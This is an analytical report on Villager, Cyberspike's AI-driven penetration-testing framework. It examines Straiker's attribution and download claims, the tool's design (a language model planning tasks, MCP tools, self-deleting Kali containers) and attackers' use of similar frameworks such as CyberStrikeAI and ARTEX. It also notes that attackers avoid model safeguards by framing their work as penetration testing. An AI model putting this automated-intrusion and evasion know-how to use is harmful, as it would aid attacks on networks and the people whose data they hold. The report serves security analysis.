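# Villager: Cyberspike's AI-Driven Penetration-Testing Framework

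## What did Straiker find, and how strong is its evidence?

Villager is a software package that uses a language model to plan and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. An operator types a goal in ordinary language, and Villager splits it into steps and runs hacking tools to complete them. A group called Cyberspike, apparently based in China, published the package in July 2025 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software. Anyone can download it for free.

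Nearly all public knowledge of Villager comes from *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025), a report by two researchers at the security company Straiker, published on 11 September 2025. They described the package's code, traced its publisher and called Villager a successor to Cobalt Strike, a commercial red-team product that criminals adopted. They also counted 10,030 downloads and concluded that tools of this kind were already being used in real attacks. Their account of who published Villager is well supported. However, the download count is a poor guide to the number of users, and they published no evidence that anyone had used Villager in an attack.

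### Who published Villager

A PyPI user named stupidfish001 released the package on 23 July 2025. Regalado and Rousseau identify the user as a former player for HSCSEC, a Chinese "capture the flag" team. In these contests, hackers compete to break into deliberately weakened systems. Regalado and Rousseau came across the package while listing the subdomains of Cyberspike's web domain.

Several pieces of evidence connect this person to Cyberspike. The PyPI account uses an email address at HSCSEC's domain, while Repology, a site that tracks software packages and their maintainers, lists the same person with an address at Cyberspike's domain. A test script inside the package sends requests to a language model on a Cyberspike server, and Villager fetches the system image for its hacking tools from another Cyberspike server. The model's name begins with "al-1s", a label that also appears outside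 Straiker's report. On PyPI, the summary of an early release reads "A dataset container for al-1s project", and the summary of a companion package, *kali driver*, mentions the same project. The attribution looks solid because, although someone could fake an email address in a listing, an outsider would have little apparent reason to build a package that depends on Cyberspike's own servers.

It is less clear who is behind Cyberspike. Its domain was registered on 27 November 2023 to Changchun Anshanyuan Technology Co., Ltd., a Chinese company listed as a developer of AI and application software. Regalado and Rousseau found no working website for the company and only a short description of it on a Chinese recruitment site. Archived copies of Cyberspike's old website carry the company's registration number, which confirms the connection. The researchers' claim of a "complete absence of any legitimate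 business traces" seems too strong. A company registration, a recruitment listing and an archived sales page are traces, if thin ones, and a small firm whose website had lapsed would look much the same.

Regalado and Rousseau say Cyberspike first appeared on the day the domain was registered, but the product history they reproduce lists version 1.1.0 under 19 November 2023, eight days earlier. Unless that date is wrong, the product is older than the domain, though nobody has established by how much.

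### The 2023 product and AsyncRAT

In 2023, Cyberspike sold a different program, also called Cyberspike. According to The Hacker News, a security news site that looked at the archived pages, the company marketed it as a tool for simulating network attacks so that organisations could evaluate and strengthen their defences.

Regalado and Rousseau found an installer for version 1.1.7 on VirusTotal, a public service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. They installed the program, but it required a login and the login server did not respond, so they seem to have judged the product mainly from its files. Its plugins could view and control a victim's desktop, record keystrokes, switch on the webcam and take over Discord accounts. Together they made up a remote access trojan, malware that gives an outsider control of someone else's computer. The researchers matched the suite to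 AsyncRAT, a well-known trojan that has been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2019. They also found a plugin for Mimikatz, a program that extracts Windows passwords from memory.

The AsyncRAT match is probably right, but the evidence doesn't fully support the wording. Regalado and Rousseau call the components "physically the same binaries" because three representative files match in format, programming language, size and purpose. Two files can match in all of these and still have different contents. The usual test is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's entire contents, but they don't cite matching hashes. They also note that AsyncRAT has close descendants, such as DCRat and VenomRAT, which antivirus products often confuse with one another. Still, three files of identical size and function would be a strange coincidence, and it is hard to doubt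 that the suite came from AsyncRAT or a near relative.

The reuse of AsyncRAT doesn't show a tie to any particular criminal group, because anyone can copy its code from GitHub. Red teams also use remote-control software and Mimikatz. The webcam and Discord functions are harder to justify, since a company testing its own defences has little need to take over an employee's Discord account. Regalado and Rousseau conclude that Cyberspike built the suite for penetration testing "and probably malicious operations". That seems fair as a suspicion, but not as an established finding.

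All of this concerns the 2023 suite. Regalado and Rousseau do not report finding AsyncRAT or Mimikatz in the Villager package. Nothing in Straiker's report supports the statement in Hackread's *China-Linked AI Pentest Tool 'Villager' Raises Concern After 10K Downloads* that the old trojan components "now appear to be part of Villager's backend".

The label "China-linked" rests on a Chinese company registration, a product site in Chinese, a server hosted in China and the author's past membership of a Chinese competition team. Villager also uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but this adds little because people all over the world use DeepSeek's models. These details are good grounds for saying where the developers are, but they are not evidence that the Chinese state directed the work, and Regalado and Rousseau do not allege that it did. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting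 tool has appeared online* relayed a remark from The Register that such competitions in China feed recruits to the country's intelligence agencies. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what any one former competitor went on to do.

Neither Cyberspike nor stupidfish001 seems to have responded publicly to the report, in English or Chinese. The closest thing to a comment is on PyPI, which still offered the package, then at version 0.2.1rc1, in May 2026. The author's only description of it there was "This was an experimental technology project". The past tense might mean that the author had dropped the project, or wanted to play it down after the publicity.

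### The download count

Villager made the news for its 10,030 downloads. The Hacker News soon reported nearly 11,000, and Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads*.

Some arithmetic shows that the total hides an uneven history. From 23 July to 11 September is 50 days, so 10,030 downloads come to about 200 a day. But while Regalado and Rousseau were watching, they saw a little over 200 every *three* days, or about 67 a day. At that pace the package would have collected some 3,350 downloads in 50 days. The other 6,700 or so, two thirds of the total, must have arrived faster, in one or more bursts before they began to watch. (Or the two figures come from different ways of counting, which is also possible.)

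Bursts of this kind are normal on PyPI, and many involve no human users. Some organisations keep mirrors, complete copies of the repository that automatically download every new release. According to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*, downloads therefore jump on days when an author publishes a new version, and mirrors probably inflate the counts of little-used packages in particular. Automated systems that build and test software also add downloads, and these are hard to separate out.

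Straiker's download count comes from PyPI Stats, a service run by the Python Software Foundation. PyPI Stats excludes known mirrors from its totals unless it notes otherwise, but it publishes the overall series both with and without them. Regalado and Rousseau do not specify which version they used. Even the version without mirrors excludes only four known mirroring programs, so it could still include downloads by other automated tools, such as a security company's scanner that fetches every new package to look for malware.

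How much of this applies to Villager has to be inferred. Straiker examined a build numbered dev52, PyPI holds an earlier one numbered dev20, and each release PyPI lists has two files. If the numbers run in sequence and the author uploaded most of them, Villager had about 50 releases, or 100 files, in seven weeks. Each mirror or scanner that collected every file would have added 100 downloads, and 67 such programs would account for the entire surplus of 6,700. Nobody has measured this, and the author may have skipped numbers, but the estimate shows that Villager could have reached 10,000 downloads with little human interest.

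The steady rate of about 470 downloads a week is open to the same doubt. Mirrors and analysis bots download everything, so *SpellBound* (2020), a paper on malicious packages with lookalike names, assumed that a package with fewer than 350 downloads a week may never have reached a real user. Villager was only a little above that threshold, which is six years old and may be too low now.

There are considerations on the other side. PyPI itself displays no download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", as Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* puts it, and some of the inaccuracy lowers them. The standard installer keeps a local copy of what it has fetched, so a second installation may not register, and one company's mirror can serve many people unseen. Villager's total is also large for a newcomer. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*,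 ran an experiment on a random set of Python packages whose median count, with known bots removed, was about 20. If Straiker's figure excludes mirrors, Villager was far above the ordinary. The same experiment shows how easily anyone can move such a number, though, since the researchers raised the median to 100 with a script that downloaded the packages repeatedly. (The higher counts attracted no detectable extra downloads afterwards.)

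The jump to nearly 11,000 has no settled explanation either. At 67 a day, 970 more downloads would take about two weeks, yet Security Boulevard's *Chinese-Made Villager AI Pentest Tool Raises Cobalt Strike-Like Concerns* (2025) gave the higher figure in the same week as Straiker's report. Researchers and reporters may have rushed to download the tool, or the higher figure may have come from a different counter. *PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk on the pitfalls of PyPI download statistics, notes that the counting site Pepy gives higher totals than PyPI Stats.

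Someone could still check the download figure. PyPI Stats keeps data for only 180 days, so it no longer covers the summer of 2025, but PyPI's underlying records are a public dataset on Google's BigQuery. They list the date, version and installer type for each download, which would be enough to separate most of the mirrors from everything else. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for Villager, and people still cite the figure from September 2025. Some real people surely installed the package, but it is unclear whether they numbered in the dozens or the thousands, and even a perfect count wouldn't show what they wanted it for.

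### The claim of "active use on VirusTotal"

Near the end of their report, Regalado and Rousseau make the much more serious claim that they discovered the framework "in active use on VirusTotal". They write that this confirms AI-orchestrated attack tools are "already deployed in the wild".

An upload to VirusTotal shows only that someone had a copy of a file and wanted it scanned, so it does not confirm an attack. The uploader may be a victim, but may equally be a researcher, a company's automatic filter, or a developer checking whether antivirus products detect the program. The uploads that Regalado and Rousseau document are of the 2023 Cyberspike suite, which was built on AsyncRAT, and they describe no language model in it. The installer they traced reached VirusTotal on 10 December 2023, the same date the product history gives for that version. That timing fits a developer or an early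 customer at least as well as a victim. They present no VirusTotal record for Villager, and they name no victim, compromised network or incident.

The phrase "in the wild" may be part of the problem. Regalado and Rousseau first use it to describe a package they found on a public repository, and Villager was in the wild in that loose sense. By the end of the report, they use the phrase to mean deployment in attacks. Most of the text in between is properly conditional. They describe a "realistic risk" that criminals will adopt Villager and what it could do "in adversarial hands", and the two attacks they walk through are scenarios based on the framework's capabilities. Straiker may have seen something at a client that it could not publish, but nothing in the report suggests that it did.

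Reports on other tools give examples of evidence of use. In the same month, the security company Check Point reported that attackers were trying to use HexStrike AI, a comparable framework, to exploit newly disclosed flaws. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers an analysis of actual campaigns, one of which involved CyberStrikeAI.

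Straiker also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells security for AI agents. Its report includes an offer of a free AI risk assessment, a webinar invitation and a term the company coined, "AI-powered Persistent Threats". The first recommendation is to install a gateway that inspects the traffic between AI models and their tools. Much published research on hacking tools comes from companies in this position, and that alone is not a good reason to dismiss it. Anyone can check the domain records, archived pages and package files, and Straiker would have had little to gain by misreporting them. The incentive is more likely to have influenced how alarming the company made its findings sound.

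### How the press hardened the claim

Most reporters took the alarming version, and several went beyond it. Security Boulevard wrote that Straiker had reported Villager already in use to orchestrate and automate attacks, which is at least a natural reading of that closing passage. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* opened with "Hackers are deploying", and its headline attributed all 10,000 downloads to hackers, although mirrors, scanners and curious students also add to download counts. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the VirusTotal sentence without comment and referred to the discovery of a "campaign", though Straiker had discovered a package. TechRadar wrote that Straiker had concluded threat actors were "most likely" among the downloaders. That is a reasonable guess, but Regalado and Rousseau do not estimate who the downloaders were.

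Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) are about as worried as anyone about AI-run attacks, and their paper *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* lists several cases in which criminals had used AI models. The paper has only one sentence on Villager, which describes what the tool does and which model it uses, and does not claim that anyone had used it in an attack.

The strongest version of the claim appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *Chinese AI Tool 'Villager' Automates and Scales Cyberattacks* classes Villager as an "AI Incident", the category for harm that has already happened, and explicitly rejects the milder category of "hazard". A language model generated the summary and reasoning, and the entry carries a notice that the information should not be taken as the OECD's official view. The grounds for the classification are Villager's association with malware and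 hacking groups and its "widespread adoption, including by likely threat actors", a phrase close to TechRadar's. On the published evidence, "hazard" would have been the better label, because nobody has yet identified a person or organisation that Villager harmed. Anyone who uses the monitor to count harms from AI will still include Villager.

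## How does Villager work, and what has it been shown to do?

Villager connects a language model to a collection of hacking tools. The model only produces text, so it can suggest scanning a server, but other software has to run the scan and report the result. Villager does this and keeps track of the plan.

### From a goal to a tree of tasks

The goal an operator types in has a short title, a longer description and a definition of success. In Regalado and Rousseau's example, the task is to test a website for vulnerabilities, and success means listing those an attacker could exploit.

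The model splits the task into subtasks, and a component called the task relation manager records which subtasks depend on others. For example, the system has to identify what software a server runs before it can look for flaws in that software. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. The operator can view the resulting tree of tasks as a graph, alongside a detailed log of each task.

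If a subtask fails, the model makes a new plan. Regalado and Rousseau mention only this replanning, but eSecurity Planet's *AI Penetration Testing Tools* (2025) also credits Villager with "retrying failed attacks with slight variations". This stronger wording resembles a Check Point remark about AI attack tools that The Hacker News quoted in its article on Villager.

Villager uses Pydantic AI, a Python library that checks whether a model's output fits a format the programmer has defined, because an ordinary program can't act on loosely worded text. The check covers only the format, so a bad plan can still pass.

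Regalado and Rousseau use "command and control" to mean the interface between the operator and Villager, but the term usually means the channel to software on compromised machines.

### The tools

Villager calls its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. To add a tool, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the tool's functions and the inputs they need. Villager, acting as the client, sends this list to the model, which picks a function. The server runs the function, and Villager returns the result to the model. An MCP server can be very simple. Many of the tools in *PentestMCP* (2025), a separate toolkit for AI penetration testing, just pass requests to the command line of an existing security program. MCP lets developers add tools without rewriting the rest of the system, but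 it adds no hacking ability of its own.

Many of the tools come from Kali Linux, a free operating system that bundles hundreds of security-testing programs. Villager runs Kali in containers, which are isolated software environments that a program can create and delete on demand. When the model needs a network scanner, Villager starts a Kali container and runs the scanner there.

Villager can also operate a web browser, which helps with modern websites because much of their work happens in the visitor's browser, where a network scanner can't detect it. For jobs that no ready-made tool covers, the model can write Python code or operating-system commands, which Villager executes directly. Regalado and Rousseau list this function separately from the Kali containers, which suggests that the code runs on the operator's own machine. If so, a mistaken command from the model could damage that machine.

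The last component is a store of 4,201 prompts, or written instructions for a model. Villager searches the store for entries relevant to the current step and adds them to what the model reads. Regalado and Rousseau say the prompts help the model to write exploits and make decisions. They also call the store a "vulnerability database", but that term means a list of known flaws in particular products, and a prompt could be as general as advice on approaching a login page. They give no breakdown of the collection, so it is hard to tell how much expertise it holds.

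### A website test

Regalado and Rousseau give the example of an operator who asks Villager to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a website. The model creates four subtasks: map the site's subdomains and services, identify the technologies behind them, test for common weaknesses, and exploit any it finds. If the site runs on WordPress, a popular publishing system, Villager starts a Kali container and runs a WordPress scanner. If it finds an interface meant for other programs, it uses the browser to examine how users log in.

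A fixed script could do much of this, since its author could include a rule for WordPress. But when a site returns something the author didn't foresee, a script stops or continues down its list, while a model can interpret the response and propose something to try. The model is less predictable, however. It may produce different plans for the same task on different days, and one plausible misreading can make all the later steps useless.

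Regalado and Rousseau write that Villager's verification system "ensures each step succeeds before proceeding". That seems too strong, because the test for success is a sentence in ordinary language. Presumably a model decides whether the work has passed, and a list of imaginary vulnerabilities looks much like a list of real ones. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source frameworks of this general kind on exercises that required recovering a hidden string, called a flag. Eight of the 13 reported a false flag at least once, and switching to stronger models did not eliminate the problem.

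### Which model does Villager use?

According to Regalado and Rousseau, Villager uses DeepSeek v3, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. Villager connects to it through an OpenAI-compatible interface. Many providers accept requests in that format, so switching Villager to a different model would probably take little work.

The package's test script instead uses the model on Cyberspike's server. The model's name ends in 20250421, which looks like a date three months before Villager's release. Regalado and Rousseau say only that the model "looks like a custom model". The script allows 100 rounds and up to ten simultaneous workers, which suggests that it tests the server's speed or reliability. It also uses the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, a routine that splits text into the units a model processes. This is weak evidence about the model's origin, because programmers often borrow that tokenizer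 to estimate the length of a text.

Cyberspike may have trained its own model, adapted DeepSeek v3, or run an unchanged copy under its own label. In the last two cases, the script would be consistent with Straiker's description. The server may also have been used only by the developers. The model's origin matters because a specially trained model might be better at hacking than the standard one, or refuse less often. The server also raises a privacy concern, since an operator who relied on it would be sending Cyberspike the names of targets and the weaknesses found in them.

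### Dependence on Cyberspike's servers

The evidence that Villager depends on Cyberspike is firmer for the Kali containers. Each one starts from an image, a stored template of the operating system and its tools, which Villager fetches from Cyberspike. The code that Regalado and Rousseau reproduce specifies the image by a general label, without a cryptographic hash to fix its contents. Cyberspike could therefore change what users run without releasing a new version of Villager, and reading the package's code wouldn't reveal the change.

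Nobody seems to have reported anything harmful in the image, and a ready-made one saves set-up time. But Cyberspike could have used the official images that Kali's developers publish. A professional tester who runs Villager is trusting a little-known supplier with access to a client's secrets. Cyberspike's server can also record the address of every machine that requests the image, which is a risk for criminals who use Villager. Such records would measure Villager's use much better than the PyPI count, which includes mirrors that copy the package without ever starting a container.

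If the server stopped responding, as the login server for the 2023 suite did, new users of Villager would be unable to get the Kali tools unless they supplied a replacement image.

### The self-deleting containers

Villager's containers delete themselves and their logs after 24 hours, which The Hacker News described as "effectively covering up traces of the activity". They also use random ports for SSH, the remote-login protocol through which Villager controls them. Regalado and Rousseau list both features under "forensic evasion" and say they make the containers difficult to detect.

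Deleting a container mostly erases evidence on the operator's side. It removes the tools' output and command history from the machine where Villager runs, but not the target's server logs, firewall records or security alerts. A company under attack would therefore see the same scanning whether or not the container was later deleted. Investigators who get hold of the operator's machine would lose evidence, though they might still find the task logs that Villager keeps outside the containers. If an intruder installed Villager on a computer inside the victim's network, however, the deletion would destroy evidence on the victim's side.

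The random ports are even less suspicious. Villager's code leaves the port number blank, and Docker, the software that runs the containers, assigns a free one. This is common when one computer runs several containers, because two of them can't use the same port. Disposable containers are also ordinary engineering practice, since a fresh one has nothing left over from the previous job and old ones waste disk space. Automatic deletion is a little awkward for legitimate testers, who need records for the client's report, but it is weak evidence of what Cyberspike intended.

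### What has anyone measured?

Regalado and Rousseau describe what Villager's parts are for, but they give no success rate, and their attack scenarios are illustrations. The more ambitious scenario begins with a flaw in the code that a website runs in visitors' browsers and ends with Villager installing a way to keep its access. It leaves out a step, because a flaw of that kind doesn't normally let an attacker take control of a machine and install anything on it. Adkins and colleagues wrote that Villager uses DeepSeek to "completely automate attack chains", but they don't give a measurement either.

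Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Villager. Peng and colleagues did not include it among their 13 frameworks, but that isn't a judgment of its quality. They searched academic papers, competition entries and GitHub, and don't mention searching PyPI.

Their study is still the closest available comparison, because all 13 frameworks ran on DeepSeek v3.2, a later version of the model Straiker names. The test was a set of 22 website-hacking exercises. Some of the results bear directly on Villager's design:

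- **Stored knowledge:** Four of the six frameworks tested with and without their knowledge bases scored higher without them, because irrelevant entries misled the model. Villager's 4,201 prompts could have the same effect. Stored knowledge helped most reliably when it contained tested exploits for specific known flaws.
- **Number of tools:** One framework, CyberStrikeAI, scored about the same with a reduced set of tools as with the full set. Access to everything in Kali may therefore add less than it seems to.
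- **Task trees:** Frameworks that organised their work as trees or graphs tended to do better on long tasks, which favours Villager's approach.
- **Chained attacks:** On an exercise that required combining several flaws, only about 17% of attempts completed the chain.

Peng and colleagues also tested two general-purpose coding agents, giving them a simple prompt and a Kali terminal. The agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised frameworks, though the best framework scored 83. A dedicated framework evidently does not guarantee better results than a plain agent.

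Changing the model can matter far more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

DeepSeek's models were weaker on this test. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a successor to the model in Villager, got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even then. However, a full-length run with V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, against about $85 for Opus 4.6, so an operator could run it some 70 times for the same price. Repeated attempts help with tasks the model sometimes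 gets right, but much less with a step it never gets past.

The sharpest contrast comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a better-defended simulated network whose designers deliberately built in no route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

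The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model ran with its cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave it a head start. An attacker using the public version against a monitored company would have a harder task. However, these advantages do not explain the gap between the models well, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and never succeeded. On a different set of multi-step attacks, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

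The software around a model can still make a large difference to its performance. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested several AI agents and ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A purpose-built framework called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the professionals, while existing agent set-ups such as Codex did worse than most of them.

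This makes it hard to say how capable Villager is, even for someone who has the code. With the DeepSeek model of 2025, it may well have struggled with anything beyond simple targets. With one of the strongest models of late 2026, it might do far more, or its task manager and stored prompts might only hinder the model.

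## Has Villager followed the path of Cobalt Strike?

Straiker warned of a "realistic risk" that Villager, like Cobalt Strike, would go from a legitimate testing tool to one that attackers use widely. Fifteen months later, there is no public sign that this has happened. But attackers have adopted similar AI attack frameworks, and criminals were using two of them, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, within about three months of their release.

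### What happened to Cobalt Strike

Raphael Mudge, an American security researcher, released Cobalt Strike in 2012 so that red teams could imitate the later stages of a real intrusion. It mainly provides command and control (C2), the channel through which an operator directs software on compromised machines. The tester first gets a small program called Beacon onto a computer in the client's network. Beacon contacts the tester's server at intervals, collects instructions, carries them out and sends back the results. The tester can use Beacon to copy files, steal passwords and move to other computers.

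All of this is just as useful to criminals. Fortra, the American company that now owns Cobalt Strike, vets its customers and charges thousands of dollars a year per user, so most criminals instead obtained leaked or trial copies, removed the licence checks and shared the cracked versions. By about 2020, ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers were using them routinely. Microsoft said in 2023 that ransomware families associated with cracked copies had been linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

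That year Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, won a US court order against the servers behind cracked copies, in a case based partly on copyright. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus, an international police action. According to Europol, the police reported 690 internet addresses to hosting providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them within the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

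The 80% figure comes from Cobalt Strike's owner and covers only copies of that product. Some attackers had already moved to rival C2 tools, so intrusions of this kind may have fallen by much less.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Straiker's worry applies to both Cobalt Strike and Villager. A tool that imitates attackers well has to do what attackers do, so criminals can use it with little modification.

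However, Cobalt Strike is mostly used after a tester has broken into a machine, and a skilled person decides what to do next. Villager is meant to break in as well, with a language model making the decisions.

The attacks of 2026 suggest that attackers use AI agent frameworks together with traditional C2 software. ARTEX, a free framework that a developer calling themselves Autumn-27 published in July 2026, has a design close to Villager's, with one agent to plan the work and others to carry it out. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from the networking company Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, explains that ARTEX comes without any traditional C2 software, though an operator can connect some through the Model Context Protocol. Talos found ARTEX deployed alongside separate C2 tools such as AdaptixC2, which serves the same function as Cobalt Strike, while ARTEX does work that a human operator used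 to do. "Successor to Cobalt Strike" is therefore a poor description of what Villager does. It fits Cyberspike's 2023 product better, since that was a suite for controlling other people's computers.

The boundary is getting less clear, though. In November 2026, the security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which CyberStrikeAI took over after the initial break-in and gained control of entire Windows networks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) quotes Kaspersky's researchers as saying that the software planted on a victim's machine "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". An AI framework with a built-in channel of this kind would be much closer to what Straiker had in mind.

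Villager also differs from Cobalt Strike in price. Criminals had to crack Cobalt Strike, while Cyberspike made Villager free from the first day. This makes Villager easier for attackers to get and its spread harder to fight in court. Fortra could sue over unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, but a developer who lets anyone download a program has much weaker grounds to object to copying. Sliver is probably a better precedent for a free tool. The security company Bishop Fox released that C2 framework free of charge in 2019, and Russian state hackers were using it by 2021.

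Villager also needs a language model, which Cobalt Strike doesn't, so a company that runs a model could hinder attackers by refusing requests or closing their accounts. But attackers have found models that cause them little trouble. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems that researchers had examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the operator describes the work as penetration testing. Villager was built around an earlier DeepSeek model, so the need for a model probably didn't hold it back much.

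### Has anyone attacked with Villager?

No public report up to early December 2026 seems to describe an attack that used Villager. The closest is an entry in ThreatCluster, an automated index of security reporting, which classifies "Cyberspike Villager" as malware and logs a single occurrence on 12 May 2026. That occurrence may be only an article that mentioned the name.

A careful attacker could have used Villager several times without it becoming public, so the lack of reported attacks is only limited evidence that none have happened. A victim would see scans from ordinary Kali Linux tools, with little to show which program had selected them. Investigators tied CyberStrikeAI to attacks because its control panel was visible on the attackers' servers, but nobody appears to have published a similar survey for Villager. Many victims also never disclose attacks.

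The lack of reported attacks is still some evidence that few criminals use Villager. It was in the news in September 2025, before CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX existed, so analysts had a reason to look for it. Since then they have connected several other frameworks with real attacks, including some that were much less well known at the time. If many criminals had been using Villager, someone would probably have caught one of them. It could well have been used in a few unnoticed attacks, but adoption on the scale of Cobalt Strike seems unlikely.

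### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate campaign

A Chinese developer known as Ed1s0nZ first put CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on 8 November 2025, eight weeks after Straiker's report. The tool connects a language model to more than 100 security tools. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, reports that 21 internet addresses ran it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Sixteen of them were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong.

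Most of these addresses are evidence only that someone had installed the program. The users could have been criminals, students or professional testers, and Team Cymru links only one of the addresses to an attack.

That address was part of a large campaign against FortiGate devices, the firewalls that many organisations place between their network and the internet. Amazon's threat researchers found that the attacker had compromised more than 600 of them in 55 countries, using two commercial AI services, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek (The Hacker News, 2026). After Amazon shared the address, Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running there and also found records of traffic between the address and FortiGate devices.

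This is good evidence that the attacker, or someone sharing the attacker's server, had CyberStrikeAI, but it doesn't show that CyberStrikeAI broke into the 600 devices. Traffic records show which machines communicated, but generally not which program sent the data or what it was doing. The sightings of CyberStrikeAI also cover only part of the campaign, which ran for 39 days, from 11 January to 18 February, according to the security firm NopalCyber. Team Cymru first saw CyberStrikeAI on 20 January and last saw it at this address on 30 January. The documented overlap is therefore 11 days at most, although the program may have been running unseen for longer.

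The break-ins also didn't require a tool like CyberStrikeAI. According to NopalCyber's summary of Amazon's findings, the attacker exploited no flaw in FortiGate's software, and got in through management pages exposed to the internet and weak passwords without a second login step. A simple script can try passwords. AI may have helped more with the scale of the operation and with the later stages, when the attacker used stolen credentials to enter internal networks and targeted backup systems, a common preparation for ransomware. Amazon's account of Claude and DeepSeek doesn't establish whether the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, because the attacker could have used the models through it, through other software or by prompting them directly.

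Team Cymru also sees a "high likelihood" that CyberStrikeAI may serve hackers working for the Chinese state. It points out that Ed1s0nZ submitted the tool to a project run by Knownsec, a Chinese company that reportedly works for the Ministry of State Security, and listed (then removed) an award from a vulnerability database that the ministry oversees. These details are evidence of the developer's contacts but very weak evidence of who uses the software. The only attacker Team Cymru links to the tool was Russian-speaking and financially motivated, according to NopalCyber's summary.

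### The internet provider attack

By autumn the evidence against CyberStrikeAI was stronger. The security company TrendAI analysed a campaign against targets in Japan in which CyberStrikeAI ran 44 AI agents, according to The Hacker News. On 1 December 2026, Microsoft published a detailed account of an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker started on a Linux server running a custom web application and found the details needed to reach its database. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. The attacker also placed web shells (small scripts that let an outsider run commands through a website) on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes. When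 direct outside connections failed, the attacker built a relay inside the network within minutes.

Microsoft calls the techniques "largely familiar". The speed stood out, as did the way the attacker changed accounts, tools and routes after each failure and worked on several tasks at once. That pattern fits a language model running the operation. It could also fit a skilled person with good scripts, although a person would find it harder to do all of it in parallel.

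The attack is linked to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines communicated with a server that also hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel. Microsoft concludes that the attacker controlled a copy of the program, but reasonably cautions that this doesn't show how each action was performed or how the work was divided between human and AI. No one has shown even this much for Villager, which has not been linked to any known attack.

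The same attacker later replaced the CyberStrikeAI panel with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed Hounded. This is another difference from Cobalt Strike, which attackers had reason to keep using because they had spent years learning it and writing add-ons for it. A framework that users direct in ordinary language is much easier to replace, so use of such frameworks can grow even if any one of them disappears.

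### ARTEX and the official warnings

ARTEX seems to have spread faster than CyberStrikeAI. The FBI says that a variety of attackers have used it, and that malicious use began by August 2026, a month after its release. In one set of attacks, on South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. In another, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. But the FBI also calls the tool's traffic noisy, and says standard security software blocked some attempts to reach the central servers of Windows networks.

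Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a much larger count of 8,427, from data running from June to late November. The second figure may be larger because it adds up every panel seen over nearly six months, including those that had since gone offline. Neither is a count of attackers, since researchers and red teams run ARTEX too. (Operation Morpheus's 690 addresses make a poor comparison for the same reason, because police had picked those out as criminal.)

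Google's view shifted in the same period. In September, its threat researchers described the more advanced attackers as only beginning to move from asking chatbots for help to letting AI agents carry out tasks. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising defenders on highly automated intrusions that had already happened. HexStrike AI, which Check Point caught attackers trying to use in September 2025, was also still in circulation. Cisco Talos lists it among the frameworks in its account of growing real-world use.

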